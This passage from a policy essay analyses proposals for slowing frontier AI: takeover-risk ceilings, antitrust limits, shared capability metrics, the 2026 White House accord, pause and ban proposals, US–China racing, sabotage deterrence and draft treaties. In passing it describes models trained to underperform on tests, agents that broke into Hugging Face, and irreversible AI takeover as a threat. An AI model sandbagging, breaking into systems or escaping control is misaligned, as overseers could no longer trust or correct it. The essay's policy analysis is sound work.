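Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to repair a data-processing program may be doing routine maintenance or preparing a training run. An exception for safety work makes the rule more useful, but it also lets companies describe other research as safety work, which is also a problem for Amodei's wait.

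All three rules control something that is only correlated with danger. The group prefers to limit the danger itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

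Suppose three assessors estimate a company's risk for the next month at 0.5%, 0.8% and 2.3%. The equally weighted average is 1.2%, so the company has to change its plans. It might withdraw a suspicious model from internal use, pay for better monitoring, or switch to a design that is slower but easier to understand. A company with a convincing safety case could go faster, whereas a ration of computing power would give careful and careless companies the same 5%.

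The method is also fragile. In the example, without the most worried assessor, the average would be 0.65% and the company could proceed. Companies would lobby over whom the government appointed and how much weight each assessor got, and officials could use the assessments to punish a company they disliked. It would be hard to prove that an estimate was biased, but easier to prove that a company used 20% of its chips for training when the law allowed 5%.

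A ceiling of 1% a month is also very high. It is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, while American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group arrives at 1% by assuming that a full-speed transition from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover. It also assumes that regulation could reduce this risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 60%. With six companies, it would be 66% even in 18 months. A government that used this method would have to limit the total risk across all companies and months as well as each company's monthly risk.

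The group wants aggressive pacing to begin by the time companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. It recommends trying milder versions now, especially a requirement to use 5 to 20% of computing power for safety research, so that auditors get some practice before much depends on their work.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. If A and B agree to delay their next models by eight weeks, customers wait longer and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other. A court might treat the agreement as an ordinary cartel, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei says only that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named antitrust as one of many difficulties when he signed the employees' letter.

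The legal risk depends on how companies bring about the slowdown. Neither a company pausing by itself nor a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 days requires an agreement between competitors. Among agreements, sharing the design of a better monitoring system is probably easier to defend than fixing a date before which nobody will release a model. Pachocki's common limits come closest to the sort of agreement that could cause legal trouble, because developers would jointly promise not to improve their products beyond a certain point. The limits would be safer if a government imposed them or explicitly permitted the agreement.

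Uncertainty about antitrust law can itself discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise against even a harmless meeting, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can use the law as an excuse.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Companies also need a measure they can compare, and perplexity is not comparable if each company uses its own test data. Suppose companies A and B agree to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, each measured on its own code. If A's code is more repetitive, a model that scores 0.70 on it might score 0.80 on B's. A would then have to stop, while B could keep improving an equally good model.

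An outside body could score every model on one secret test set, which would also prevent companies from training on the test. But a company at the limit could stop pretraining and put its computing power into reasoning, which perplexity does not capture. The AI Futures Project would rely on a broad index of capabilities, with some private tests to make cheating harder. Companies might then train their models to do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could detect this by retraining a model on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI search the company's records for signs of such training.

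### Companies that stay out, and leaders that benefit

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals such as Anthropic, and developers that publish their models' weights, would accept a shared limit. A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join it. An American law would also cover other developers in the United States, but not foreign ones.

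Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is ahead and already does much of the testing he wants others to do. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. From the political right, The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors. It also points out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 while Amodei was its research director, and that the warnings about that model now look exaggerated.

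The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Compulsory tests and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more. Amodei's principles would exempt companies that aren't at the frontier, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A capability limit, however, hurts the leader most, because the leader reaches it first and loses its lead as others catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to propose one. It would prefer a long list of procedures that it already follows, so the critics have good reason to examine who writes the procedures.

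### What the US government has done

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation the next day, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI wanted Congress to turn recent state laws into federal ones. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

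The executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In practice, companies had less choice. Officials forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access to it into restricted tiers.

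The White House met the leading companies in early August to clear up the confusion, but kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A company can't easily plan for rules it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether officials apply them fairly. The framework deals with release, so it also does little about a model that speeds up a company's internal research for months before release.

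On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking other systems;
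2. an internal team to check that these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again;
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Altman has suggested that those discussions could include perplexity, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

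The accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft trains its own large models.

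The accord is a promise to follow certain procedures, with no capability threshold, waiting period or power to stop a training run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company can choose its own auditor, since the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. This leaves room for the evaluator shopping that Anthropic's framework tried to prevent. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage that leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

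The legally binding measures are the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June and California's transparency law. Neither sets a pace. Officials can stop a particular model on national security grounds, but no American law yet specifies how much safety work a company must do before it trains a more capable one.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

Some experts think even Amodei's full programme would be too mild and take effect too slowly. In November, Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. If he is right, a law that took Congress a year to pass would come too late, and a 60-day wait would use up much of the remaining time without solving the problem.

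Christiano's pause and Pachocki's limit would both hold development back until safety had improved. But Pachocki would let developers continue up to an agreed line first, whereas Christiano thinks they have already gone far enough. The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in the autumn. In August its members had disagreed about whether to start slowing down aggressively straight away, but after METR's report on Anthropic they called it urgent to pause or substantially pace development.

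Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His worry about authoritarian states is an objection to a one-sided pause, so Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. If he would, he and Christiano disagree mostly about what others can be persuaded to do. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how likely developers are to make AI safe while they keep building it, which diplomacy would not settle.

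In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar repeated the call on the evening Amodei published his principles, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, which the magazine thinks some existing models already have.

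A ban avoids the question of how long each wait should be, but it still needs a line between permitted and forbidden systems. If the line is superintelligence itself, regulators may discover a violation too late to act. If the line is based on early signs, the ban may cover useful products already on sale. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish AI that helps people with research from AI that has taken the research over, and AI at Anthropic and OpenAI is gradually moving from helping to taking over.

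## Racing or cooperating between states

Congress could regulate every AI company in the United States, but not those in China. One response is for the United States to race to build AGI first. The alternatives are to threaten any country that goes too far in developing AI, or to agree on limits that both countries can verify.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break this kind of argument down into four assumptions:

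- developers can build AGI soon;
- a country that controls AGI while its rivals don't can dominate them, because AGI can do most work and speed up all technology, including weapons;
- every other country's security then depends on who that is, and an authoritarian state might entrench its rule worldwide;
- another country is already racing, or probably will.

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead to do more alignment work while AI was improving fastest, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

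*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing, but one of its examples shows why a government might choose it. Suppose American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and think they have a 90% chance of controlling it. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they consider that equally bad whether China controls it or loses control of it. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back. A state that puts its own survival first will race, even though doing so endangers all of humanity.

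People have not always accepted such odds. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

American officials often talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that year that too much regulation could kill the industry. Rendall and colleagues report that during the September 2026 debate on slowing down, President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would stay ahead.

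### What a lead is worth

A lead gives the leader more time for safety work only if it eventually slows down, and racing leaves less time for that work in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which racing doubles the pace of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only to a developer that is prepared to stop when its model fails.

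Aschenbrenner could reply that the leader will stop once it is far enough ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would stop, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

A better argument for speed is that alignment researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but alignment solves only one of the five dangers they list. The other four are that people misuse an AI that obeys them, that a country goes to war to stop a rival's project, that rapid changes overwhelm society, and that people gradually hand control to AI because their competitors do. Legislatures and diplomats have to deal with most of these, and stronger models won't speed up their work much.

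It is also unclear how far ahead in AI a country must be to dominate its rivals. If AI improves through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing model weights or by distillation. Turning better AI into military strength also takes time, and depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can build.

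Abiri argues that leads fade too quickly to justify giving up safety rules, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But test scores can converge because both sides are near the top of the scale. Time is a better measure of the lead, which was still six to nine months in 2026.

Automated research would make a seven-month lead more valuable, but how much more depends on how far it speeds up progress. If only the leader had automated research and it made progress ten times faster, those seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at the old pace. With the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic, they would bring 14 months' worth. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on a much greater speed-up than anyone has measured so far.

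### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' main belief that the first superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear-armed enemy. They conclude that this makes racing more dangerous, because China and Russia would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished. The two states might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less risky than waiting.

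The United States could avoid that danger only in one of three ways:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide how close it was. This is unlikely, because satellites can see large data centres and spies can watch the people who work there.
- Its rivals might think they could still win. The race would then be so close that nobody had a lead to spend on safety.

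Good security doesn't solve the problem. Rivals will keep up if their spies can steal the research, and rival governments have more reason to attack if the spies can't.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, its developers would also be more likely to lose control of it. An advantage is decisive only if AI improves so suddenly that other countries have no time to catch up or intervene, and methods of control are least likely to keep up with a sudden jump. Success would also be dangerous, because the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

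Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could lead to war but are less sure that a country would attack to stop one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such a crisis.

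The trap applies only to people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage from AI. Someone who thinks AI will strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did, can avoid it, but also has less reason to race because coming second would be bearable.

### Whether China would hold back

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. The United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and a country that can copy the leader cheaply may see no need to hurry yet.

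Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that racers seem to assume and lower two of them. They lower the payoff for both sides racing, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not dominate.

| Outcome for a state | Racers' view | With the dangers counted | With dominance in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
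| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state that can't influence its rival therefore has nothing to gain by holding back.

Their case must also rest on the claim that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1. Restraint is worth 3p, where p is the chance that the rival responds by holding back too, so restraint is better when p is above one third. With the racers' own payoffs, p would have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these thresholds are illustrations.

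Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. Holding back is then better when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/9

An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors missed a great deal, but only if a country gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8, each side would need to be at least 33% confident in the other, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The two sides of this debate disagree mostly about how much a country would gain by racing alone.

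### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect neither a voluntary halt nor an American monopoly to work. Military planners want the very capabilities that a halt would forbid, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish a superintelligence. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the threat of mutual destruction that has restrained nuclear powers. Each country knows that if it makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project. They could do so in steps:

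1. spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often;
3. openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. attack the data centres physically;
5. threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

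They would make the standoff more stable by having countries say in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. (The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.) Inspections would show which data centres run only ordinary services, so that nobody attacked them by mistake.

A country that relies on this threat has to know when a rival has gone too far. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency would know less, yet might have to decide whether to attack. Part of the progress also comes from better algorithms, which are not confined to one building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models without huge data centres, so sabotage could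 only delay them.

Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the attacker. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck does not learn that its rival will stop the next one. To deter anyone, the attacker has to give up some of the secrecy that makes the lower steps safe.

The higher steps could start a war. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and AI companies may use their own models to find and fix security weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous training run was under way there. An open race could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether the race or these escalating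 attacks would be more likely to cause one.

The threat would be most useful if it persuaded both countries to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will, and do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes an agreement that inspectors might enforce. It would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its governing council.

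The main limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

- below 10²², developers can train freely;
- from 10²² to 10²⁴, they need approval and inspectors monitor the training;
- above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train it again.

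Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them can do 10²² operations in a week but need about two years to do 10²⁴. A small hidden group of chips could therefore escape the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would have trouble breaking the main limit.

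Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but could later rely partly on tamper-resistant devices in the chips.

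Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known points. This would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country in most cases. Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on such methods for existing chips, because an owner could refuse to install the software.

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the draft's threshold for monitoring. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have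 the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project. This last resort is much the same as MAIM's, but under the treaty, inspectors would already have looked for evidence.

Countries would phase in the agreement, starting with transparency and measures to build trust, and adding more demanding restrictions as political support grew. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues propose lifting it only after years of successful alignment research, and only once governments have strong controls on misuse.

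They admit that their plan would give up America's lead and many benefits of better AI, and that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computing. The plan also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly resume training. The full agreement does not yet have enough political support.

Timing is also a problem because the draft assumes that countries stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research. If they stop later, inspectors would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, so the draft may need these more intrusive checks sooner than its authors hoped.

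Checking compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell forbidden activity from civilian activity and when the technology is not yet part of ordinary life. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. In 2026 that looks optimistic, because companies sell their frontier models to the public and use them to build the next ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect the computers and report only whether the owner has complied. This could protect secrets if both countries trusted the AI.

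### AI 2040's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the central deal as a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the power of AI widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

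*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the two countries would first pause research on AI capabilities. The pause is temporary because the group behind the plan expects a permanent one, which it calls Plan S, to collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a time when relations between the countries are even worse. A longer pause would also give someone more time to build superintelligence in secret. MIRI's draft carries the same risk, which its authors accept because they think alignment could take decades.

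Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave normally and sometimes try to thwart it. The group presents the result as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would end at least as well. The scenario doesn't show that China would agree.

Under Plan B, the fallback if the talks fail, the United States would resume research only as fast as it must to stay ahead of China.

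### Which should come first, a pause or a deal

Lifland's group wants the United States to pause before it has a deal, partly as a signal to China. A pause gives up part of the US lead, so it is a more convincing signal than a statement. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead and their export controls on advanced chips while they seek an agreement with China.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing as a signal depends on how much China relies on American work. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for three. If Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the lead falls to six months. If half their speed comes from copying American models and methods, and nothing new appears during the pause, the lead falls to seven and a half months. In either case, the United States would still be ahead after a short pause if China didn't respond. With an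 open-ended pause, it could lose its lead entirely. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

Export controls slow the follower without making the leader hurry, so they can allow a longer pause. But they are one of China's main complaints about the United States. The United States could pause briefly while keeping the controls in place, and offer to relax some of them in return for inspections.

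### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about the risks of AI. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

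Such a channel could matter a great deal after an accident. If agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing could easily mistake them for an American attack. A quick, believable explanation might stop them from retaliating. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, though.

The US and Chinese governments described their AI talks in Shenzhen differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that the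 Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

Bessent's version is more specific, but it covers only military use. Even a firm agreement on military use would not affect the race to AGI, because a company that lets AI take over its research is not making a military decision. The Chinese version could cover that race, but it is too vague for anyone to break. Trump said the countries needed some joint guardrails but gave no details.

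The dispute over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting such sales. Rules against renting chips abroad could also help a future treaty, because enforcing them requires officials to find out where the chips are and who uses them.

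Trump's goodwill may not be enough for a deal. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted by CNA thinks this makes him less able to keep his promises. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV that it would not change America's decision to compete with China. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
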